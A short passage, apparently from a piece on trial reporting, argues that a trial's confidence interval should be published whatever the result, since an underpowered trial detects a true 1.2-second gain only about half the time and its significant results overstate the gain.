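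It should also publish the interval whatever the result. If the true gain is 1.2 seconds, the interval from a trial of this length will exclude zero only a little more than half the time, and the trials where it does will overstate the gain on average.
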